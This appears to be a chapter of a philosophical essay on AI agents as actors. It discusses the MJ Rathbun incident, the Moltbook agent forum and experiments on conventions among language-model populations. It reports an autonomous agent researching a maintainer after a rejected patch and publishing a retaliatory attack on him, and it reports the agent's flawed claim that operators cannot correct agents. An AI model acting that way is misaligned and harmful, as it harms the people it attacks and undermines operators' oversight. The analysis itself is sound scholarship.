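MJ Rathbun easily meets Floridi and Sanders's three criteria. It exchanged messages with its surroundings, worked on its own schedule, and could rewrite the file that shaped its behaviour. Latour would count it as an actor because it made a difference to what happened, and he would count the "good first issue" label that led to the quarrel for the same reason. He would still count the agent as an actor if its operator had dictated every word, so his account does not help answer the question most people asked about the incident.

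Anscombe and Davidson's approach is more useful because the agent explained itself. If asked why it had published the article, it could have pointed to *Two Hours of War*, where it wrote that one should not accept discrimination quietly. Publishing the article also led a news site to print false quotations, but the agent did not intend this, just as the person who turned on the light did not intend to alarm the burglar.

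On Davidson's view, the agent's reason must also have caused what it did. The commands listed in the post fit the explanation, since the agent looked up Shambaugh's record and then used what it found against him. But the same system wrote the explanation afterwards, and it may have supplied a motive for an action that had another cause. It had already explained Shambaugh's behavior as insecurity without evidence, so its account of its own motives should also be treated with some caution.

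### Initiative and identity

The researchers who left agents without a task wanted them to do something, but MJ Rathbun's operator wanted bug fixes. If the operator's statement is true, nobody asked for the public feud that followed. The instructions to blog and answer comments gave the agent an opportunity to respond, but they didn't determine whether it would do so with a question, a better patch or an attack.

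On the other hand, attacking a maintainer after a refusal is hardly original. A reader called Kiloku, commenting on Shambaugh's first post, described the article as a generic "callout" adapted to the situation. Arendt would add that revenge is a predictable reaction, and the agent was retaliating for the refusal. On her terms, the apology looks more like a beginning than the attack does, because it ended a quarrel that could have continued, although the operator's rebuke may have prompted it.

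The events that followed fit her account of action much better. The agent entered a practice people had built over years, failed to get its code accepted, and started a story that neither it nor its operator controlled. The episode also meets Markell's condition, since maintainers, journalists and strangers all treated the article as something they had to answer.

The agent was easier to identify than most chatbots. It had one name and one GitHub account, and several people had witnessed its actions, so its version of events could be compared with Shambaugh's and with the record. The operator switched between models from different companies, so different models may have written different parts of its output. But its name, accounts and files stayed the same, as they would for an agent with lasting memory like the housing cooperative's Mira.

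The agent had a weaker grasp of its own identity. In a later comment quoted by Shambaugh, it claimed that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", its own name and account, had deployed it. Another reader traced its profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, so the name seems to be borrowed from her. The agent's two posts about the quarrel mainly concern "what" the parties were, presenting the agent as a victim because it is an AI and Shambaugh as a representative of gatekeepers.

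### Whether anyone could blame it

A faulty brake can cause an accident, but nobody blames the brake, because blaming someone means holding that they had reasons to act otherwise and could have responded to them. It makes sense to say that MJ Rathbun should have known better, because it had access to such reasons. Its own file contained a rule against being an asshole, and the maintainers had explained on the project's website how to contribute. On the day of the attack, it could also correctly state why projects restrict contributions.

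A sceptic will point out that a language model can argue either side of almost anything. The agent published the accusation and the apology on the same date, and they were equally fluent. What it did afterwards therefore counts for more than what it said. Shambaugh found no further attacks, which could mean that the agent had taken the criticism to heart or that its operator had told it to behave.

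The apology was better than many that people write, because it named the deed, took responsibility and offered no excuse. But it did not repair the damage. The agent left the article online, although it could correct its own posts. Earlier that day it had deleted and reposted a comment to fix a wrong web address. A correction at the top of the article would have served Shambaugh better than deletion, since he wanted the incident to remain on record.

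Ars Technica's reporter also had to apologise for false statements about Shambaugh. He took responsibility under his own name, and his employer withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments, and readers knew whom to be angry with. Both the reporter and the site had reputations to lose, so readers could see how the admission harmed them, but it is hard to say what the agent lost by apologising.

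### Promises, punishment and forgiveness

When the agent said it would read projects' rules in future, it made a promise. Each of its sessions began with no memory of the previous one except what was in its files. To keep the promise, it had to write it down, find the note at the right moment and act on it, whichever model the operator was using. The operator also had to leave the note unchanged. A person with a poor memory can rely on a diary too, but nobody else normally has the right to rewrite it. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive, little more than a week after the apology, and nobody could hold the agent to its promise any longer.

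Arendt describes forgiveness as requiring someone whom one could also have punished. In the comment about its deployment, the agent argued that it differed from an employee because a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also stop an agent from publishing without approval, or switch it off. The agent added that a boss who objects only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, though most people would think the reverse.

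Its comparison with an employee does raise a difficulty. A dismissed employee loses her income and has to explain the dismissal to the next employer. If Matplotlib had banned MJ Rathbun, the agent's operator could have opened another account and run the same files under a new name. Shutting the agent down would have stopped it for good, but whether that would have punished it or only protected other people depends on whether it had anything to lose.

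Shambaugh offered the agent grace and asked for the same in return. He later explained that he had written his reply mostly for future agents that might read the page, to help them understand how people behave there. He had held off on the ban because he was curious what would happen. His response was patient and decent, but forgiveness in Arendt's sense is for the sake of whoever did the deed, and Shambaugh was thinking mainly of others. He could forgive the operator in the full sense, because the operator is a person who made choices and could make amends. Shambaugh calls the operator's apology half-hearted.

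### Actions without consequences

Shambaugh thinks the general danger from such agents matters more than his own reputation. In hiring, journalism and law, people assume that an action can be traced to somebody and that a reputation is hard to build and hard to destroy. Agents like MJ Rathbun separate actions from consequences, because they can research and publish at almost no cost while their operators can remain unknown. Shambaugh describes the agent as "ephemeral, editable" and endlessly copyable, and says society has no way to correct its bad behaviour. He wants rules that make agents identifiable, make operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this.

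Anonymous people have harassed others online for decades, so part of the danger is old. The operator escaped the consequences by staying anonymous, which doesn't depend on the nature of the software. But agents make harassment easier. Shambaugh imagines one person using a hundred agents to defame thousands of people, and he notes that readers would have to do the work of checking the claims.

When a group's membership is known, its members can find whoever is behind an agent. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* raises the possibility of agents writing the articles and exams that volunteer actuaries now produce. The profession would presumably identify and discipline the agents' creators, though the magazine's writer sounds unsure. Matplotlib's maintainers could not do this, because anyone can open a GitHub account.

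Some of Shambaugh's readers wanted to recognise agents as parties in their own right, and one called for AI to have the same rights as humans. A natural objection is that personhood for agents would let operators shift responsibility onto them. An operator would decide what the agent may do and take the credit if it succeeded, but could blame the agent if it harmed someone. The agent has no money, cannot go to prison and can reappear under another name, so the victim could get no redress from it. In a comment on Shambaugh's second post, a reader who signs as "ag" made the related charge that people in AI profit from blurring the line between what users intend and what machines generate.

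The operator's statement gives the charge some support. In it, the operator repeatedly contrasts what the agent did with what it had been told to do, as if the lack of an order removed the operator's responsibility. But even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator chose to give the agent its accounts, not to check its posts, to tell it not to ask, and to let it run for six days after the attack.

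The objection is weaker against calling the agent an actor. It depends on responsibility being fixed in amount, so that assigning some to the agent leaves less for the operator. Among people this is often false. Ars Technica's reporter and his employer both accepted responsibility for the invented quotations, and neither admission reduced the other. In the same way, one can hold that MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, that it had reason not to, and that its operator must answer for the damage. Shambaugh replied in roughly this way on the pull request, telling the agent how it should have objected and naming whoever had deployed it as the responsible party.

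A drawback of this combined view is that if the operator bears every consequence, the agent's responsibility amounts to little more than being the right one to address. Addressing the agent may still be useful, because an objection sent to it can reach the system that will write the next post, while the operator may not be reading. But an actor that never bears consequences is a marginal one. In practice, people may also confuse being answerable with being liable, which is a reason to settle who is liable before anyone gives agents a legal status of their own.

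### Exclusion or a rule about the task

The agent complained that Matplotlib had judged it by its identity instead of its code. "Performance is performance", it wrote, arguing that the mathematics was the same whoever had written the code. Shambaugh had left the task undone so that a beginner could practise on something real. He had already found the improvement, measured it and described the solution, which he says took him longer than making the change would have. The agent's argument would be good if the purpose of the task had been to make the library faster, but an agent's solution would take away a beginner's chance to practise.

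The accountant is human, which shows that the rule need not rest on prejudice against machines. An experienced programmer who collected beginners' tasks would also defeat their purpose. Still, the maintainers drew the line between humans and AI, and the agent was in one sense a newcomer. Shambaugh's reason for treating it differently was that teaching an agent that will soon disappear is wasted effort. That could turn out to be false of some agents. If one learned from reviews, kept what it had learned and contributed for years, the maintainers would need another reason to refuse it a beginner's task.

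A reader, John, argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the change for its small benefit, as he would have had to do for a human. Another reader, Iori, replied that a human whose code fails can still learn from the explanation. The reply is sound. Giving the small benefit as the reason would also have been dishonest, because the maintainers reached their verdict on the code only after the quarrel had begun.

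The project also has a reason to refuse agents' contributions in general. Fuqua's *Agentic Smack Down* quotes Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, who wrote that agents "change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". An agent can produce a patch in minutes, but a volunteer takes as long as ever to check it, even when it is good. As of June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* bars agents from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting. People may use AI to understand the code or get ideas if they understand what they submit and take responsibility for it.

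This rule goes well beyond protecting beginners' tasks, and it excludes agents. Whether it wrongs them depends on whether they could meet its requirements. If a patch breaks something two years later, the maintainers want to find whoever proposed it and get an explanation. MJ Rathbun was gone within weeks. However, a project could meet this need by admitting an agent whose operator had registered under a real name and agreed to answer for it, and it wouldn't have to decide what the agent is.

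Shambaugh also asked agents not to comment on the project's AI policy, though he allowed that an agent might ask for an explanation of a decision. The agent's complaint is most serious here, since people who live under a rule can usually argue about it. But each person in a discussion has only one voice, whereas an operator could send fifty agents with different names and the same file behind them, and the maintainers couldn't tell how many parties they were hearing.

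## Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

In late January 2026, about two weeks before MJ Rathbun's quarrel with people, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a website where AI agents write to one another and people are only supposed to read. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with agents posting in topical communities called "submolts", commenting on posts and voting on them. Within days, agents there were debating whether they were conscious, and some had proclaimed a republic and a religion. Moltbook is a natural place to look for evidence that machines can share a world with one another, because most of what an agent encountered there came from other agents.

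According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Schlicht says he wrote none of the site's code and had his AI assistant, Clawd Clawderberg, build it. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, which draws on NBC News, quotes him saying the assistant also welcomed new users and deleted spam without his help.

### How agents joined and why they came back

Moltbook was built for agents running on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. An owner gave the agent a sign-up link, the agent registered, and the owner confirmed the registration by email and a post on X. As Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026), the agent then installed a file of instructions and added Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent to go through a checklist. At each check, the agent downloaded the current steps from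 Moltbook's server and followed them. It read the feed, sometimes commented or posted, and stopped. Checks ran about every four hours at first, and every thirty minutes from 5 February. The timer brought agents back whether or not anyone had replied, and the site's operators could change the steps at any time.

Owners chose their agent's model and the file describing its personality, and they could also tell the agent what to post. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blog post from the forum's first days, suggests that these instructions ranged from "post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word. The blogger asked his own agent to take part, and its comments resembled all the others. Agents can therefore write such comments without dictation, but that doesn't show whether the agent or its owner came up with any particular post.

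*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. The site was intended to work that way, but for the first few days anyone could post as any agent because its database was open to the public. The breach took the site offline for about 44 hours from 31 January, and every agent needed a new key to return. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched 106,916 X accounts to agents and found that nearly every account had a single agent. The two counts may be compatible, since many registered agents never posted and one person can have several X accounts.

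Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, which by then claimed about 2.8 million agents and 2 million posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents, so posting seems to have continued after the sale.

### A religion within days

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers nine days during which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It describes two days of "tribal bonding", two of institution building, and a stable society from the fifth day. The agents developed governance, economies and organised religion. One agent founded "The Claw Republic", which it called the first government of "molts", and published a manifesto. Another announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Its followers called themselves Crustafarians,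 after crustaceans, which molt their shells.

*Agents in the Wild* calls this an "illusion of sociality", because the agents rarely answered one another and 88.8 per cent of their comments were shallow. The agents that most often discussed consciousness interacted the least.

We need to know whether agents started these episodes before asking how agents responded to them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of posts. An agent woken by a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner can prompt it at any moment. For each agent with at least three posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. If an agent's posts come 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart, the coefficient is about 0.2. If they come 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours apart, it is well above 1, although the mean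 is 4 hours in both cases.

Li treats values below 0.5 as a sign that an agent is running by itself and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts, 26.5 per cent scored below 0.5, 36.8 per cent scored above 1 and the rest fell in between. Li then used keywords to find the first post in each of six widely reported episodes.

| Episode | Timing of the agent that posted first |
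|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between (0.88) |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to classify |

None of the six began with a clearly regular agent. The phrase "my human" obviously comes from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

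Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove these episodes, which is more than the method can show. The timer only wakes the agent, which then decides whether to post. An agent that posts every four hours five times in a row, then finds nothing worth posting for 40 hours, gets a coefficient above 1 because it is selective. Scripts can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a lower threshold of 0.7 and counted comments as well as posts. They classified 99 of the 100 busiest agents as irregular, though these agents acted far too fast for anyone to have been prompting them by hand.

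Li had no agents of known origin to test the method on, but regards the shutdown as confirming it. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. However, every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. An early post therefore shows that the agent's owner was paying attention, but the owner need not have written it.

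Astral Codex Ten reports a different account of the religion's origin. The owner of the agent that founded it, who goes by rk, says the agent started the submolt "while I slept". This could be true even if Li is right that rk's agent often received prompts, because the coefficient describes an agent's whole posting history and cannot show who initiated a single post. Li's results do rule out treating the religion or the manifestos as clear cases of machine initiative.

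### Reciprocity

Agents could still have taken up ideas that people planted and made something of them together. To find out how much they responded to one another, most studies of Moltbook measure reciprocity. They draw a link from one agent to another if the first has ever replied to the second, and then calculate

reciprocity = links with a counterpart in the opposite direction / all links

Suppose Finch and Heron have replied to each other, Wren has replied to Heron, and Kite has replied to both Finch and Heron. Two of these five links are mutual, the ones between Finch and Heron, so reciprocity is 40 per cent. Kite's owner then has it comment once on a post by each of 45 other agents, none of which replies. There are now 50 links, and reciprocity falls to 4 per cent, although Finch and Heron are still talking. The measure also ignores how much each pair says, so one exchange of greetings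 counts as much as a month of argument.

Two further studies give figures for other periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows agents for about a month.

| Study | Period | Agents | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 6,159 | 19.7% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 9 days | 27,269 | 4.1% |
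| Li | 10 days | 22,020 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 month | 148,335 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | About 120,000 | 3.3% |

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Holtz includes replies to comments, whereas Li includes only comments on another agent's posts. If Heron answers Wren beneath Heron's own post, Li doesn't count the answer. The link becomes mutual only if Heron comments on one of Wren's posts. Spam probably explains another part. Four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of all comments in Li's data, nearly all on 5 February, after Holtz's data end. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, so Li thinks one person controlled all four. The accounts would have lowered reciprocity in the same way as Kite.

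Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 30 to 60 per cent in human online communities and 22 per cent on Twitter. The Twitter figure is a poor comparison because it counts people who follow each other, which requires no conversation. Still, even Holtz's 19.7 per cent is below the 30 to 70 per cent he cites for some human networks.

In other respects Moltbook looked like a human network. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that a few agents did most of the posting and that interest in posts faded over time, as it does among people. Holtz found that agents were on average only 2.91 links apart. But he warns that such patterns also appear in systems with no social life, so reciprocity and conversation length are better evidence of it.

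### Replying or posting side by side

The conversations were short. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6 per cent of posts received no comments. Among threads with comments, 85.6 per cent had no replies to those comments, and in 91.4 per cent the post's author never took part again, whereas authors on Reddit take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads. Many comments had little to do with the post above them. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to classify arguments, and it found no connection in 64.6 per cent of the comparisons.

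The same program classified 34 per cent of comments as supporting what they replied to, so agents did not simply ignore one another. It classified only 0.01 per cent as disagreeing, but it was trained on human debates and may have missed some disagreement.

Astral Codex Ten describes a better example of an exchange. An agent called Emma told a story about something that happened the previous year. Other agents doubted it and asked for support, since the software most of them ran on had only just come out. Emma replied that its owner had described the episode on Reddit, where the blogger found an eight-month-old comment that mentioned Emma by name. Emma had backed up its claim with evidence the other agents could check, though the blogger could not rule out that the owner had supplied that evidence.

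A simple explanation for the lack of such exchanges is that, until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking whether anyone had replied. A person whose job was to post every half hour without checking for replies would also have a low reciprocity score. If so, the agents' absence from their own threads reflects the design of the site.

The new checklist in March tested the design explanation, because it told agents to make replying to activity on their own posts their first priority. Posting fell by 48 per cent, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to a new line telling agents not to post just because time had passed. This suggests that many agents were following the new version. Yet the share of threads in which the original poster took part barely changed, from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. This counts somewhat against the design explanation, but the data cover only four days after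 the change. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute posters' absence from their own threads to the models in one part of the paper and to the instructions in another.

Even if the checklist explains most of it, no rule stopped agents from looking for replies earlier. Most people who post a question return to see the answers without being told to. The agents could have done the same but mostly didn't, which showed little initiative, much like the agents that read through public-service folders and waited. This is better evidence of their interest in getting replies than of their ability to hold a conversation.

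Reciprocity is an imperfect sign of sociality. People can take part in public life by listening to a speech or reading a newspaper, without answering the speaker or the journalist. Conversely, two agents in an Anthropic experiment with a vending machine sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", according to Astral Codex Ten. Their conversations would have scored 100 per cent for reciprocity, even though neither agent said anything the other could disagree with.

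### Complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues found stronger signs of a shared life. They examined 189 submolts with at least 100 posts each, and a language model judged that 130 had recognisable conventions for what to post. Researchers have studied in laboratories how conventions form among agents, but Moltbook provided an unplanned test of what happens when someone breaks them.

A scheme for creating digital tokens flooded the site with posts containing nothing but a line of code. On 9 February there were 356,389 of these posts, 96 per cent of the day's total. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in submolts that had nothing to do with tokens, and classified 305 as complaints. In one, an agent complained that there were "zero actual conversations". Agents discussed the flood in 60 submolts that it had not affected and complained about it in 30 of them, so some agents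 objected on behalf of communities other than their own.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, report no evidence that agents enforced norms. Agents could downvote posts, but downvotes came to only 0.6 per cent of upvotes, and 6.7 million comments received just 1,084 downvotes. Both findings can be right, because agents can complain about an offence without acting against it. The complaints were posts about the spam and may not have reached whoever was responsible. They were also few compared with the nearly 600,000 token posts over the month.

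The operators could intervene more directly. On 14 February they added to the instructions a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the largest submolt. The daily number of such posts there fell by 83 per cent, but their share fell by only about five percentage points because other posting also declined. Moltbook does have norms, but the operators make the rules, and the agents can complain but have little say in them.

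### Ohly on machines that talk to machines

Ohly wrote before Moltbook existed, but he considered whether language models that interact could form a community. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A community consists of individuals, and what makes someone an individual is more than any list of properties.
2. The profiles that emerge when language models exchange messages consist entirely of such properties.
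3. For the machines, it makes no difference whether a model is talking to itself or to another model, since it processes the text in the same way.
4. Only human observers, who interpret the exchange as if people were having it, tell the parties apart.
5. So machines that talk to machines do not form a community.

The first two steps restate his view of individuality, which forum data could not refute. The third and fourth steps can be compared with what agents did on Moltbook.

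Much of the evidence supports him. In Li's data, 85.9 per cent of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed and only 0.8 per cent through one agent mentioning another by name. Agents mostly reacted to whatever appeared, regardless of who wrote it. Feng and colleagues tested whether an agent's posts fitted its description of itself. They set a similarity threshold that only 5 per cent of randomly matched posts and descriptions exceeded. When matched with the agent's own description, 5.8 per cent of posts and 11 per cent of comments exceeded it. Li likewise found that agents did not develop consistent topics or styles, so few others would have had reason to notice if two agents had swapped accounts.

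But human observers would have had trouble noticing too. If the agents' writing barely distinguished them, people told them apart by their account names, which agents could also read. The fourth step therefore depends on an advantage that people mostly lacked.

A few agents also differed in ways that mattered to a conversation. One Indonesian owner used his agent to remind his family to pray. When another agent described what it was like to be moved to a new model, this one commented from an Islamic perspective. Its owner later tweeted that it had met another Indonesian's agent and made the introduction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that agents could have things to teach each other, even though most run on the same model, because they may discover things in their separate jobs. As with the housing cooperative's Mira, the third step fails whenever the agents have different experience.

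Ohly can reply that experience is just another property and doesn't make anyone an individual. His argument then rests on its first two steps, and what happens between machines is irrelevant to it. His conclusion still describes early Moltbook fairly well, because agents rarely used their differences. Better memory or a different checklist could change that, but on Ohly's view no such change could make the agents a community.

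### Acting in concert

Power in Arendt's sense arises when people act together, which requires more than doing the same thing at the same time. Commuters who board the same train are not acting together, and neither were the agents that created tokens on 9 February, since each could have created one without the others. The four accounts that commented within seconds of each other were well coordinated, but if Li is right, one person controlled all four.

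The Claw Republic and the Church of Molt look more promising because both invited others to join. But to act together, their members would have had to take on obligations and hold one another to them. Announcements were more common. In Li's data, about 91 per cent of the content on the six reported themes was new posts rather than replies. The few hundred agents who complained about spam come closer to having a common cause, but the studies don't report that they agreed on a response.

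Lasting associations also need members who stay. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, and 92.7 per cent of them had been silent for more than two days when the forty-day period ended. Two days is a short silence, so some may have come back. Others had probably stopped because their owners lost interest. One agent that stayed active wrote, in the site's second most popular post at the time, that it kept forgetting things and found this embarrassing. It had registered a second account because it no longer remembered the first. Any agent that had accepted its promise under the old name would have had to work out for itself that the new name belonged to the same agent.

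## Experiments on populations of agents, with and without death

Nobody controlled the conditions in which Moltbook's agents met, and researchers often could not tell an agent's contribution from its owner's. In laboratory experiments, researchers write every instruction themselves and can repeat the same situation many times. These experiments show that language models can settle on shared conventions without central direction. One researcher has also asked whether a population can have a culture if nothing is lost when its members die.

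### One round of the naming game

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that a group shares even though another would work equally well, such as shaking hands instead of bowing. To study how conventions form, researchers have had people play the naming game, in which pairs of players try to choose the same name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it. A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model.

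In each encounter, the program pairs two agents at random and shows both a list of ten letters. Each picks a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its score and the letters that it and its partners picked in its last five encounters. If one agent picks F and the other J, for example, both agents' prompts will include those picks in the next encounter, when each will probably have a different partner.

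Every population ended up using a single letter, although agents earned nothing extra when the whole population agreed. With three of the four models, this took about fifteen rounds of pairings across the population. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of 200 also settled on one letter, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

### Preferences that arise between agents

Some letters won far more often than others, even though no letter was better than another. In a version with only Q and M, agents with an empty memory chose each letter about half the time, but populations running on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 of their runs, and those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26 of 40.

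Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to how agents respond to their first few encounters. After a success, an agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a failure it almost always switches. The two letters begin to fare differently at the third encounter. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed with M and then Q goes back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that has failed with Q and then M goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This makes matches on M slightly more common, and each match leads both agents to use M again.

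A follow-up study by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used pairs of words. Populations settled on "her" with two models and on "his" with two others, though single agents of all four had nearly the same initial tendency. The winning word became more predictable as the population grew. Testing one agent is therefore not enough to predict what many copies of it will agree on.

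### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn a convention. They started with a population in full agreement and added agents that always used the other letter.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
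| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold is zero for Llama 3.1 because its agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25 per cent, and theoretical models give values between 10 and 40 per cent.

The committed agents' position in the network matters too. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest. They took the agents' choice probabilities from language models. The median threshold was 3 per cent when the committed agents had the most contacts, 35 per cent when they had the fewest, and 16 per cent when the researchers placed them at random.

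The committed agents changed what everyone did, but they showed no initiative, because the researchers had fixed their choice in advance. The other agents adopted that choice because they kept losing points. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, drivers also adapted to avoid collisions, but only after politicians had proposed the change, argued about it and voted. Keeping to a convention takes little thought, and the naming game has no equivalent of Sweden's political process.

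### Whether the models knew the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspect that the models were reproducing material from their training data. They showed the rules to fourteen models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. A model that can predict how such games end may act on that prediction. They note that people can do this too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts.

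In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that every model they asked answered as if it were playing against one opponent. If agents kept their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the population would never agree. An agent following a memorised script also wouldn't give in to a minority. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that 24 GPT-4o agents moved towards a common label even without rewards, a setup that looks less like the textbook game.

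The reply is convincing about the choice of convention, because the agents could not have learned from a textbook to prefer M. But they coordinated with a population they did not know existed. In a similar experiment with people, several participants guessed that their partners were changing. The prompt also asked the model which letter "Player 1" should pick, which, as Flint Ashery and colleagues say, makes the model an outside observer forecasting the game. People can follow a convention without knowing how many others follow it, but to act together in the way that Arendt thinks creates power, they must know that there are others.

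### Loss, arrival and succession

Agents in the naming game can agree on a letter, but none of them is born or dies. *Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) argues that human social life exists to help mortal beings deal with three problems, none of which these agents face. When people die, any know-how they haven't passed on disappears (loss). Newcomers know almost nothing, and others have to bring them in (arrival). Each generation also has to hand over what it cannot keep (succession). For example, a baker can feel when dough is ready but can't fully explain it, so she takes an apprentice while she is still able to work. Liu regards teaching, inheritance, tradition, kinship and much of trust as responses to these problems.

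To test part of this argument, Liu simulated a population of simple learning programs, which were not language models. Each agent tries to match a hidden string of ones and zeros by making small changes and keeping those that help. Agents die, and new ones take their place. An agent's skill can exist in the agent itself or in a shared record of limited size that newcomers can read. Three conditions differ in what happens at death:

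- Skills copied: the successor receives everything the dead agent could do. Nobody writes anything in the shared record.
- Skills lost: the successor starts out ignorant, and only what agents have put in the record survives.
- No succession: each successor starts from scratch, with no help from earlier agents.

The population kept improving in the first two conditions but levelled off in the third. Liu then gave only the shared record to new agents that knew nothing. Random guessing gets about half the digits right, so a score of 0.50 means that they learned nothing from the record. The newcomers scored about 0.50 when skills were copied and about 0.93 when skills were lost. The established agents were almost equally skilled in both conditions, at 0.93 and 0.92. Liu concludes that the copying population was capable but had no culture, since its skills existed only inside its members.

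### How much the set-up decides

The newcomers' low score under copying follows from the design. The simulation gave nobody a reason to write in the record, so the newcomers received an empty one. Liu acknowledges this and calls the contrast "structural". The reported effect size, Cohen's *d* of about 42, is far above the 0.8 that counts as large in behavioural research, but it mainly reflects how completely the conditions separate the two groups. A population that copied skills and also kept a record would have been a useful comparison, because companies that run many copies of a language model also keep manuals, code and logs that a new system could read.

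A further experiment let agents evolve the habit of sharing. Writing in the record now carried a penalty, agents inherited their tendency to write, and those that performed better had more successors. On average, agents shared no more when death destroyed their skills than when successors received copies. Sharing had an advantage at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one. Liu's explanation is that newcomers could usually relearn the task within their own lifetime, so a record was rarely worth the penalty. On this account, loss makes a record necessary for skills to survive but doesn't lead agents to create one. This is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that culture "arises only under irreversible loss".

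Liu also compared the simulation with real family trees and academic lineages, measuring how closely the status of a parent or teacher predicts that of a child or student. The correlation was about 1.0 when agents copied their skills, 0.39 among European nobles, and 0.05 among mathematicians and their doctoral students. Among Chinese elites it fell from 0.55 under the Tang dynasty to 0.08 under the Qing, as examinations replaced inherited office. The figure for agents adds little, because a perfect copy is bound to resemble its original. Liu presents the match as consistent with the theory rather than as proof.

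The study is a preprint by a single author, and its experiments on inheritance involved no language model. Liu tested one in other games, but with only three replications. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the model defected heavily near the end (an effect of 0.89). When Liu removed the game's name and gave the choices neutral labels, the effect fell to zero. Liu takes this to mean that the model had recognised a famous game rather than worked out a strategy. That supports Barrie and Törnberg's general worry, though the model might also have stopped defecting because it did not understand the relabelled game.

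### Language models that hand over notes

A language model never starts out as ignorant as Liu's newcomers. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that it brings extensive knowledge and assumptions about social behaviour from its training, whereas earlier research mostly used agents that began with no prior knowledge. Researchers therefore need tasks that the models cannot already know if they want to study succession among them.

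In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with invented rules. In one, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to find out which settings the lamps indicate. An agent that knows nothing about a world fails, while one with a 300-character summary of the rules almost always succeeds. In the first arrangement, one agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In the second, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters.

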